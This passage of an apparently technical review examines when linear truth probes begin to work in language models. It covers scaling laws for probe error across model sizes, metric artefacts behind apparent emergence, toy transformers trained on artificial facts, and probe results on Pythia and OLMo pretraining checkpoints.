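Measured results suggest that a small label budget can be even more misleading than in the example. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the CC++ probe needed only about 790 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.85, so with 1,000 it did better than the predicted 0.82. On the smallest model, the fitted half-way point of 8,177 labels implies an AUROC of about 0.53 with 1,000, which is even closer to guessing. The formula's estimates of how many labels are needed are least reliable for targets close to the floor. It predicts that the smallest model's probe needs 50,000 to 60,000 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80, but the probe needed about 310,000.

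The choice of probe changes these numbers as well. For the last-token probe, error falls more gradually as labels increase, and Wu and Wei added a steepness constant g to the formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g).

On Qwen2.5, this probe has α = 0.28, B = 304 and g = 0.61. Its B is small, so it gets close to its own floor with far fewer labels. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher than the CC++ probe's. The CC++ probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones.

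With a million labels, the CC++ probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the smallest model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. So the AUROC gap between the smallest and largest models is about 0.20 with the last-token probe but 0.12 with CC++. An experimenter who reads only one layer at one position will therefore exaggerate the effect of size, even with unlimited labels. Perhaps small models spread the relevant information over more layers and tokens, or hold it at a position the last-token probe doesn't read.

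A nonlinear probe doesn't help here, unlike in the first Othello experiments. Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's weighted sum with a small neural network of up to 256 hidden units. With a million labels, this lowered AUROC by 0.001 to 0.004 on average across 13 base models. The remaining error is therefore unlikely to come from truth being stored in a simple nonlinear form at the last token.

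### How a metric can create a threshold

Researchers have long disputed whether apparent thresholds in language models' abilities are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

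Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is about p^L, assuming independent errors. As model size increases, this score stays near zero over a wide range and then climbs steeply. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives about L(1 − p), which changes as smoothly as p does.

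World-state probes can produce the same effect. In Hazineh and colleagues' 8-layer Othello model, linear probes correctly classified 90.8, 99.1 and 99.5 percent of squares after layers 1, 5 and 6. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probes would get the whole board right 0.2, 56 and 73 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the rise less steep. Scoring by whole boards can therefore make a probe that already gets most squares right after one layer appear to start working only in the middle of the network.

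Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Performance on four-digit addition jumped with model size when they required an exact answer, but improved smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct the answer. With more test questions, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the task, were right more often than chance. In published results on BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent abilities" in small image networks by counting an image as reconstructed only when its error fell below a cut-off.

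Their point about test questions also applies to small truth datasets. On Bao and colleagues' 49 test statements, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.56 would be indistinguishable from guessing, but the difference would be easy to detect on Wu and Wei's 36,000.

Any pass mark for a probe can make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a pass/fail ability as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, and this probability can rise sharply while the score changes gradually. For example, if repeated probes on a model have AUROCs that vary only slightly, nearly all of them will fail a criterion of 0.75 when the average is 0.72, and nearly all will pass when it is 0.78.

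But some jumps remain under a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed near 25 percent until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

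They checked this with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, also began to rise at about the same loss. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter. The early improvement could come entirely from the model becoming less confident in its guesses.

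The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and naming chemical elements. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some claimed jumps are artefacts, and leave open that others are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute over metrics is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. For example, a model that gets four of five digits in a sum right has made progress, but its answer is still wrong.

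AUROC doesn't depend on a pass mark, and Wu and Wei's curves show no jump between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. This is good evidence against a sharp threshold for this task and range of sizes. But a continuous metric can still change abruptly, as AUROC on negations did in the two-feature model.

Du, Zeng and colleagues also found that models of different sizes performed alike at the same pretraining loss. If this extends to probes, loss might explain why an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 can match a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Checking this would take some care, because losses depend on the training text and on how each model splits it into tokens, so they aren't directly comparable between model families.

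### What the laws leave out

Holding out whole relations makes Wu and Wei's test harder than the usual random split. But the test statements still come from the same dataset and are all short and affirmative, so a probe that detects close association could do well on them. The laws therefore can't predict how well probes transfer to negations or other kinds of text, and that transfer may improve with model size at a different rate.

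They also mix two effects of size, because larger models know more facts and Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects. Their sycophancy dataset offers a partial check. In it, a user makes a claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe must detect whether the claim is false. The dataset includes only facts that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had judged correctly in both the true and the false version. The fitted CC++ error still fell steeply with size, from about 0.15 to 0.02, which suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. But only about one truth pair in eight passed this filter, fewer than the one in four that would pass with random yes-or-no answers, so many of the facts that passed may have been lucky guesses.

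Predictions for larger models are useful but imprecise. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smallest models in a family and predicted probe error at the next size up, for both probes and six tasks. With the largest number of labels, 72 percent of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97 percent were within 0.05. Across all label counts, only 47 percent were within 0.02. A prediction error of 0.02 is also large for the best probes, since the CC++ probe's error on the largest Qwen2.5 was 0.056.

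Wu and Wei also note that they fitted the laws to base models, while a deployed monitor is usually applied to a model with further training. Formulas fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models overestimated the last-token probe's error on the assistant versions by 0.084 on average. Wu and Wei found that error falls as pretraining continues, and they suggest that a fuller law would include training length.

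The study's most important gap for finding when probes begin to work is its lack of small models. None has fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, and with enough labels, probes on even the smallest do far better than chance. If the Qwen2.5 size law held for smaller models, probe error would reach 0.5, the level of guessing, at about 4 million parameters and would be worse than guessing below that. The real curve must therefore flatten somewhere between 4 million and 500 million parameters, and only experiments on much smaller models can show whether it flattens gradually.

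## Small transformers trained on artificial facts

Researchers can't control which true and false statements a published language model was trained on, so they can't easily use probes on such models to find out why a truth direction forms. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial facts and chose how often the statements were false. Judging by its dimensions, their main network has fewer than a million weights, several hundred times fewer than the smallest model Wu and Wei probed.

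### Why next-token prediction might favour a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a truth direction helps a model predict the next token because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than usual to continue "the Earth is" with "flat".

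They checked the hypothesis on MAVEN-FACT, a corpus in which annotators labelled the events mentioned in 2,913 articles. Of the 71,274 events whose label was certain, about 2.1 percent were false. If false events occurred independently, the probability that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.00044, but the actual rate was 0.0009. Finding one false event therefore raises the chance that another event in the article is false from about 2.1 to 4.3 percent.

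This is only indirect support, because these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The talks did not take place", for example, the event is labeled as not having happened, even if the sentence is true. Events that didn't happen may cluster for reasons unrelated to the author's reliability.

### What the truth bit is worth

Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, as in "France, Paris, Germany, Berlin". Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the generator picks both at random. A network that has learned the facts can therefore predict from "France, Rome" that the second attribute will be random too.

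To work out how much this helps, suppose the network knows all the facts and there are |A| possible attributes. Its loss on y′ is −log₂ of the probability it gave the attribute that appeared. We can ignore the small chance that a random attribute is correct.

- Without the truth bit, the best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ and spreads 1 − ρ over the others. The loss is −log₂ ρ on a true example and log₂|A| − log₂(1 − ρ) on a false one.
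- With the truth bit, the loss is zero on a true example and log₂|A| on a false one.

Averaging over true and false examples and subtracting gives the saving:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Average saving (bits) | Saving on a false example (bits) | False examples in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
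| 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

When false examples are rare, knowing the truth bit reduces the average loss only slightly, but it greatly reduces the loss on each false example. At ρ = 0.99, the 1 percent of examples that are false account for more than 80 percent of the total reduction.

### The network learns the facts long before the probe works

The main experiment used ρ = 0.99, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The network had one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard length. It had no feedforward block, the part of an ordinary transformer layer that processes each position separately. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes to distinguish true examples from an equal number of false ones, and averaged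 the results over five runs.

The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, by which time each subject had appeared about 500 times. It then gave the memorised second attribute a probability near 1 on both true and false examples, so it was confidently wrong on nearly all the false ones. The probe began to work only after about 7,500 batches, and it improved abruptly. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute on false examples, as we would expect if it had started to use the truth bit.

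The facts presumably come first because a network can't recognise "France, Rome" as false without knowing what goes with France. But this doesn't explain the further delay of several thousand batches. The rarity of false examples probably contributes, since 7,500 batches contain only about 9,600 of them. The onset also came later as ρ increased, although the probe eventually worked even at ρ = 0.999. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the exact timing.

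They also varied the width of the residual stream and used four different numbers of facts, from 512 to 4,096. The table gives the range of the probe's final AUROC across these four numbers.

| Width | AUROC at the second subject, x′ | AUROC at the first attribute, y |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 64 | 0.75–0.92 | 0.50–0.53 |
| 128 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.57–0.62 |
| 256 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.57–0.60 |

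At x′, the probe did no better than chance in the narrowest network but worked in all the wider ones. This could reflect a minimum size for representing truth, or the narrowest network may have failed to memorise the facts.

The probe's position matters just as much. Most truth studies probe the end of a statement, which here is y, but the probe did poorly there even in networks where it worked well at x′. The network needs the truth bit only at x′, where it predicts the second attribute, and its attention can compare x with y there directly. In four of five runs with three-layer networks, the first layer instead computed the truth bit at y and the second copied it to x′, so a probe could read it at both positions.

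### How cancellation produces a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the truth direction with an even simpler network. Every token has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others, and attention averages the tokens so far with equal weights. Training changes only a matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to this average.

Let e be a token's input vector and u the direction that raises its predicted probability. After training on 20 subjects, W had a clear pattern. With all its coefficients set to 1, the contributions of a subject and an attribute are

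W e_x = −e_x + u_g(x) and W e_y = e_g⁻¹(y) − u_y,

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. France contributes a prediction of Paris and subtracts its own input vector. Paris contributes France's input vector and subtracts a prediction of Paris.

The truth direction then arises in three steps:

1. The contributions of the subject and attribute add up. For "France, Paris", everything cancels and the sum has a squared length of 0. For "France, Rome", the sum is −e_France + u_Paris + e_Italy − u_Rome. These are four perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the squared length is 4.
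2. Attention halves the sum because it averages over two tokens. The residual stream at y also contains the attribute's own vector and a vector marking its position, each of length 1. The total squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. (The position vectors also contribute to the average, but those contributions cancel when the coefficients are equal.)
3. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its length. The position vector is the same in every example, so its size after normalisation depends only on this length. It is 1/√2 = 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for a false one. A linear probe can read this single number and classify each pair by whether it is above or below 0.64.

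Without the third step, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs. For example, "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" are true, while "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" are false. Before normalisation, the activations of the two true pairs have the same sum as those of the two false pairs. Any weighted sum of the activations therefore gives the true pairs the same total score as the false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it. The black-and-white Othello probes failed because of the same exclusive-or problem.

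Their second theorem states this result for general coefficients. If W has the pattern above, truth is not linearly separable at y without normalisation, but normalisation makes it separable if the cancellation makes true and false pairs differ in length. The theorem also gives a formula for the margin, the distance from the cut-off to the nearest example, but the proof leaves out the halving in step 2. With all coefficients equal to 1, the formula gives 0.149, but the probe they construct separates the two classes with a margin of only 0.065.

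The same cancellation affects the next prediction. After "France, Paris, Germany", the prediction of Paris has cancelled, so Berlin has the highest score. After "France, Rome, Germany", the prediction of Paris remains, so Paris and Berlin tie. The network is therefore less confident after a false pair, as it should be. But this mechanism captures only part of the possible improvement, because the second attribute after a false pair is completely random and the best prediction would give all attributes the same probability.

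The one-layer network in which all the weights are trained behaves similarly. Along the main direction of variation, a subject's vector is roughly the negative of its correct attribute's, so the two nearly cancel when the attribute is correct. A probe applied before normalisation scored no better than always guessing the more common class, but one applied immediately after it worked. The signal may arise differently in larger models, since Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation between true and false in Pythia-6.9B.

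### What happens when every example is true

At ρ = 1, the training data contains no false examples, so encoding a truth bit does not reduce the loss. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, no truth direction appeared, but one did appear in the simpler network with fixed attention. It separated true pairs from false ones even though the network had been trained only on true pairs.

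Their third theorem shows how this is possible. In a version without position vectors, two large training steps on predicting y from x and one on predicting y′ are enough to produce the pattern in W. Almost all the change comes from true examples. The truth direction is a by-product of learning the facts and can form without being useful to the network.

The two set-ups differ because a network with trainable attention can learn to ignore the first pair. When every example is true, the first pair doesn't help predict y′, and Ravfogel and colleagues show that training pushes attention towards x′ alone. Information about whether x and y match then never reaches the position where the network makes its prediction. Their calculation doesn't explain why a network with trainable attention keeps using the first pair when ρ is below 1, but the saving of H₂(ρ) is an obvious possible reason.

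The hypothesis about text and the proposed mechanism are therefore partly separate. With fixed attention, the mechanism can produce a truth direction without any false statements to cluster. When attention is trainable, the network must learn to keep attending to earlier statements, which probably improves its predictions much more on the artificial data than on ordinary text. In the artificial data, if the first statement is false, the second is almost certain to be false too, whereas one false event in MAVEN-FACT raised the chance of another by only about two percentage points. These experiments don't show how weak the correlation can be before the truth direction disappears.

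### The same experiment with sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences about relations such as the language a person speaks. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute from the same relation, then joined two true or two false sentences to form each training example. The transformers had 2, 5 or 9 layers, each with two attention heads and a feedforward block. They trained each model on one relation at a time, with ρ = 0.99.

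The networks again memorised the facts quickly. They developed a linear truth code later and, as they did, became less certain on false examples. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer separated true from false examples almost perfectly. Memorisation took about the same time at every depth. Runs differed mainly in how quickly the networks became less confident in the memorised attribute on false examples.

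They also report results for a one-layer model trained on sentences about where people work. Its probe accuracy rose early, fell and then rose again. A low threshold could therefore place the onset in the early rise and a higher one in the later rise.

### False context and steering in Llama-3-8B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on natural text by giving Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, sentences about the languages people speak, preceded by either true or false sentences of the same kind. The model's loss on the correct answer was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, which means the probability of that answer was about 4.5 times lower.

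The hypothesis predicts this, but it doesn't show that a truth direction causes the effect, because the model might just be imitating the pattern of wrong answers in the prompt. To test the direction itself, they computed the mass-mean direction at layer 11 and added three times this vector at every token position. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

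The intervention shows that this direction can affect the answer, but adding such a large vector doesn't measure how much the direction contributes when nobody intervenes. Comparing its effect with that of a random vector of the same length would also help.

Later work gives mixed evidence on this point. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions reliably reverses models' outputs. It also finds that adding context changes these directions. The directions with and without context are almost perpendicular in early layers and become more similar in the middle layers, but they are never identical. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by contrast, suggests that the directions that transfer most widely may not help make the model's outputs truthful.

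### When false statements follow a rule

The artificial facts also make truth unusually easy to identify, because the true attribute is in effect the one that appears most often with a subject. Even at ρ = 0.5, with 512 attributes, the correct attribute follows its subject about 500 times as often as any particular wrong one. Real falsehoods, however, can be common and consistent with one another, as in a conspiracy theory.

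An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), trained 4-layer transformers on arithmetic from artificial agents. The errors were systematic because each operator had one true meaning and one false one, such as addition and subtraction. The paper then trained linear probes to predict whether the network would give a true answer, and tested them on operators left out of the probes' training data.

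The probes did better when some agents were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none. When each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, the results varied much more between runs. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a network can form a general notion of truthfulness only if truthful sources have something in common. However, each equation began with the agent's name, so the network could infer from the name how truthful the source was. Ravfogel and colleagues' examples contain no such cue, so the network must compare the first statement with what it has memorised.

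When errors are systematic, a network can also store two answers to the same question. Joshi and colleagues found that a probe could read the true answer 92 to 100 percent of the time and the false answer 79 to 96 percent of the time, whichever agent was speaking. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored at most 48 percent. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent.

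In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and systematic errors. Each maths problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probabilities the network gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A network that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50 percent.

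| Weights | Correct share, random errors (%) | Correct solution beats a single wrong one, random errors (%) | Correct share, one false rule, equal lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these networks preferred correct solutions by the stricter measure. When the errors followed a single rule, none did. The one-against-one comparison misleadingly suggests a preference at every size, because random errors can take many forms and each wrong solution gets only a small share of the probability. The correct solution can then be more probable than the wrong one it is compared with, even if the network doesn't prefer correct solutions.

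The apparent size threshold in the second column is partly an artefact too, because small networks put much of their probability on solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the 3.5-million-weight network put only 64.1 percent of its probability on the correct solution, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest network.

Krestnikov didn't train any probes, so his results don't show whether these networks had a truth direction. In Ravfogel and colleagues' set-up, one could still form if the false examples followed a systematic rule, because identifying the rule behind the first attribute would help predict the second. A linear probe could then separate examples that follow the true rule from those that follow the false one. But if both rules were equally common, the training text wouldn't identify either as true, and the direction would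 only distinguish one consistent set of claims from another.

### Other limits and other explanations

Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism is probably only one of the ways a truth direction can form. Their artificial data contain a single relation, so each subject needs only one attribute. In ordinary text, a person has a birthplace, an employer and a native language, and the network must use the relation to select which stored fact to compare. The CounterFact networks were also trained on one relation at a time, so they don't show whether a truth direction learned from birthplaces would work for employers. The artificial facts also lack logical connections, such as the rule that a city in France is in Europe.

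The simple networks have no feedforward blocks either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that feedforward blocks in small pretrained models can write against the truth direction.

A more general explanation for linear representations doesn't depend on false statements clustering. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes theoretical work in which the usual training loss and the softmax output favour a linear structure. The theoretical guarantees cover only the last layer, but the survey reports that probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness often work best in the middle of the network.

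## Truth probes on checkpoints saved during pretraining

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts. The models memorised the facts first, and a truth probe abruptly began to work several thousand batches later. Pretraining on ordinary text could produce a different pattern, because new facts keep appearing and some appear far more often than others. Researchers can check this using the checkpoints that some developers publish from throughout pretraining.

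In the 2024 paper *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian and colleagues applied linear probes for five aspects of trustworthiness to 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, they observed a pattern of fitting and compression. These terms usually mean that a network first takes in information about its inputs and later discards what is unnecessary.

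### A gradual rise in Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each input was a string of four factual statements from CounterFact, and everything before the last statement was either all true or all false. At the last statement, they measured:

- Memorisation: how often the model's top prediction was the correct word.
- Entropy gap: how much less certain the model's prediction was after a false context than after a true one.
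- Probe AUROC: how well a linear probe could tell from the activations whether the context was true.

| Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 60,000 | 126 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

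This probe predicts only whether the statements before the last one were true, so a high score means that the model has kept some information about their truth.

The AUROC rose gradually, without the jump seen in the toy model. Memorisation reached half its final value at about step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from chance to its final AUROC at about step 10,000. The probe therefore took about twice as long as memorisation, compared with more than seven times as long in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the rise is gradual because new facts appear throughout Pythia's pretraining. If so, the average could be made up of many abrupt changes at different times. Separate curves for facts learned early and late would help to show whether it is.

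A shortage of learned facts doesn't fully explain the low early scores. At step 3,000, the model completed 24 percent of the statements correctly. If it had learned the fact behind each of the three earlier statements with that probability, independently, it would have learned at least one of the three facts 56 percent of the time. A probe that was always right in those cases and gave every other context the same intermediate score would have an AUROC of about 0.9, compared with the measured 0.587. Some correct completions were probably lucky guesses at common answers, which would make this estimate too high, but the difference is large.

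False context also affected the model's predictions before the probe worked well. By step 3,000, the entropy gap had reached 42 percent of its final value. An average difference like this can be clear even when statements vary too much for it to be used to classify individual contexts.

The probe scores are noisy too. The AUROC was 0.383 before any training, and it fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. An untrained network has learned nothing about truth, so its distance of 0.12 from 0.5 probably comes from the sample or the fit. The score of 0.587 at step 3,000 is therefore weak evidence that the probe had begun to work. The onset is at step 10,000 with a criterion of 0.65 and at step 60,000 with a criterion of 0.80, although the score is below 0.80 again at steps 80,000 and 130,000.

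The truth signal in Pythia-6.9B also builds up gradually over many layers, instead of appearing at a normalisation step as it did in the one-layer toy network.

### OLMo-3 at two sizes

Wu and Wei ran their last-token probe on checkpoints of OLMo-3, using a million labels and the short factual statements from their comparison of model sizes. Here the probe judges the statement itself. The table shows the probe's error.

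| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing the two models because the 32B model trains on twice as many tokens per step as the 7B model, judging by the token counts in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. The first row therefore compares a 7B model trained on about 42 billion tokens with a 32B model trained on about 126 billion, so the gap between them combines the effects of model size and training length.

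Over the rest of stage 1, the 7B model's training grew 141-fold and its probe error fell by 47 percent. Assuming each doubling of training cut the error by the same proportion, the error fell by about 9 percent per doubling, and the 32B model's rate was also about 9 percent. In the finished OLMo-3 models, doubling the size lowered this probe's error by about 18 percent, roughly as much as two doublings of training. Each of these rates comes from only two data points.

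Enough training can outweigh a large difference in size. Probe error was lower for the 7B model at the end of stage 1 than for the 32B model after 126 billion tokens. After 42 billion tokens, the 7B model had a higher error than the smallest finished Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and an error of about 0.26 with the same kind of probe. A claim that truth probes fail below a certain model size therefore means little without information about how long the models trained.

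Training after stage 1 lowered the error by another 26 percent at 7B and 30 percent at 32B. At the stage-1 rate, the same improvement would have taken more than ten times as much training, so the content of the later stages probably matters, not only their length. However, the 7B model's error rose slightly between the end of stage 2 and the released version.

These series start too late to show when the probe first beats guessing. After 10,000 steps, the 7B model's AUROC was already 0.71.

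### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo-3, it starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with training on preferences between answers. At both sizes, with a million labels, probe error after supervised fine-tuning was within 0.002 of the error at later checkpoints, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first step.

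Post-training reduced the probe's error more when the probe had few labels. With 1,000 labels, error dropped from 0.21 to 0.14–0.16 for the 7B model, depending on the post-trained checkpoint, and from 0.15 to 0.10–0.11 for the 32B model. Error therefore fell by about a quarter to a third, compared with 14 percent when the probe had a million labels. This suggests that post-training mainly makes the truth signal more prominent and has less effect on the best score a probe can reach.

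Some of this improvement may come from the input's chat format, since the probe reads a formatting token after the statement. A base model has probably seen little text in this format, whereas an assistant has learned to prepare its answer at that point. Probing both models at the full stop of a plain statement would help separate the format's effect from the rest of the improvement.

Two other post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037. The curve fitted to the Qwen3.5 base models predicts an error of 0.032 at that size. But the base models differ from the curve by up to 0.012, so these slightly higher errors are not evidence that post-training made the probe worse.

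### Early onsets can reflect vocabulary

A probe can reach a high score very early because its two classes use different words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* demonstrates this with moral judgements instead of factual truth, in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. It covers 37 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to distinguish the two versions of a sentence in four datasets:

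- Moral words: "She betrayed the woman" or "She greeted the woman".
- Sentiment: a description of "excellent food" or "terrible food".
- Combined moral meaning: a woman lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him.
- Syntax: a grammatical sentence or one with an error, such as two words in the wrong order.

In the third dataset, the differing words are mild on their own, and the moral difference depends on the rest of the sentence. The study defines onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

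| Dataset | Onset step | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Combined moral meaning | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The onsets follow the same order as the last column. The easier a dataset is to classify from its words, the earlier the probe works. The moral-word probe averaged 0.94 by step 4,000 and hardly changed after that. Its onset at step 1,000 shows that the model had begun to represent "betrayed" and "greeted" differently, which it could do without representing whether an action is wrong.

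The first two onsets appear to be slower than the study describes. It calls them step-like, with the probes going from chance to their final level within a single 1,000-step interval, but the moral-word probe averaged 0.76 at its onset, about 20 points below its final accuracy.

The onset for combined moral meaning is also uncertain. Four random train/test splits of the sentences gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. All four used the same checkpoints, so the variation comes entirely from the choice of sentences and the fitting of the probe.

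A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. The combined-meaning dataset contains four kinds of sentence, in which the moral judgement depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role, respectively. The study trained probes on three kinds and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. Probe accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.67 at step 2,000, above 0.70 by step 3,000 and about 0.82 from step 9,000. A word-only classifier scored about 0.60 on the same test.

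The probe passed 0.70 on the harder transfer test about 2,000 steps before it did so on the ordinary one, most likely because the ordinary onset averages all 16 layers, while the transfer scores seem to come from the more informative layers. In the final model, the best layer scored 0.858 on familiar kinds of sentence and 0.848 on new ones.

The same caution applies when a truth probe starts to work early in training on sentences that Garg's text-only classifiers could label, such as the number comparisons.

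### Noise tolerance after accuracy levels off

Once a probe is almost always right, its accuracy can't show whether the representation continues to change. The same study therefore proposes a second measure, fragility. To measure it, the study trains a probe on ordinary activations, then adds increasing random noise to the test activations until accuracy falls below 0.6. The noise level at that point is the critical noise, σ*, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

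A simple case shows what this measures. Suppose every test example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance d. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, an example stays on the correct side with probability

Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This equals 0.6 when d/σ is about 0.25, so σ* is about 4d. Critical noise therefore grows with the distance between the examples and the boundary.

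It also grows with the overall size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by eight makes d and σ* eight times larger but leaves the two classes exactly as separable as before. This activation-scale confound matters because activations in OLMo-2 1B are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones.

At step 36,000, raw critical noise was 7.1 times higher in late layers than in early ones. After the study rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size, the ratio was about 2. The remaining gap may not be a real difference in robustness, because equal noise in every direction affects layers differently if their activations vary along different numbers of directions.

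Rescaling also removed most of the apparent change in noise tolerance during training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average raw critical noise for the moral-word probe fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled value went from 13.8 to 15.0. Accuracy also changed little after step 4,000.

Comparisons between checkpoints also need rescaling, although the study recommends raw critical noise for comparing them at a fixed layer, on the grounds that activation size is constant there. In the study's own results, rescaling each layer and checkpoint separately flattened the decline, which could not have happened if activation size had stayed constant during training.

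Fragility separated some models with nearly equal accuracy. The study fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on Darwin's prose, or on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in every case. A finer, rescaled version of critical noise was 1.37 for the repetitive statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The evidence is modest because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the stories and the repetitive statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

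### A probe can succeed before the model can answer

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model can't use when it answers a question. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tests both the probe and the model's answers in OLMo-3 32B. The experimenters add the same vector to the activations at every word of one of nine numbered sentences, then ask the model which sentence they altered. They take the digit from 1 to 9 to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The probe reads the activations at the last token.

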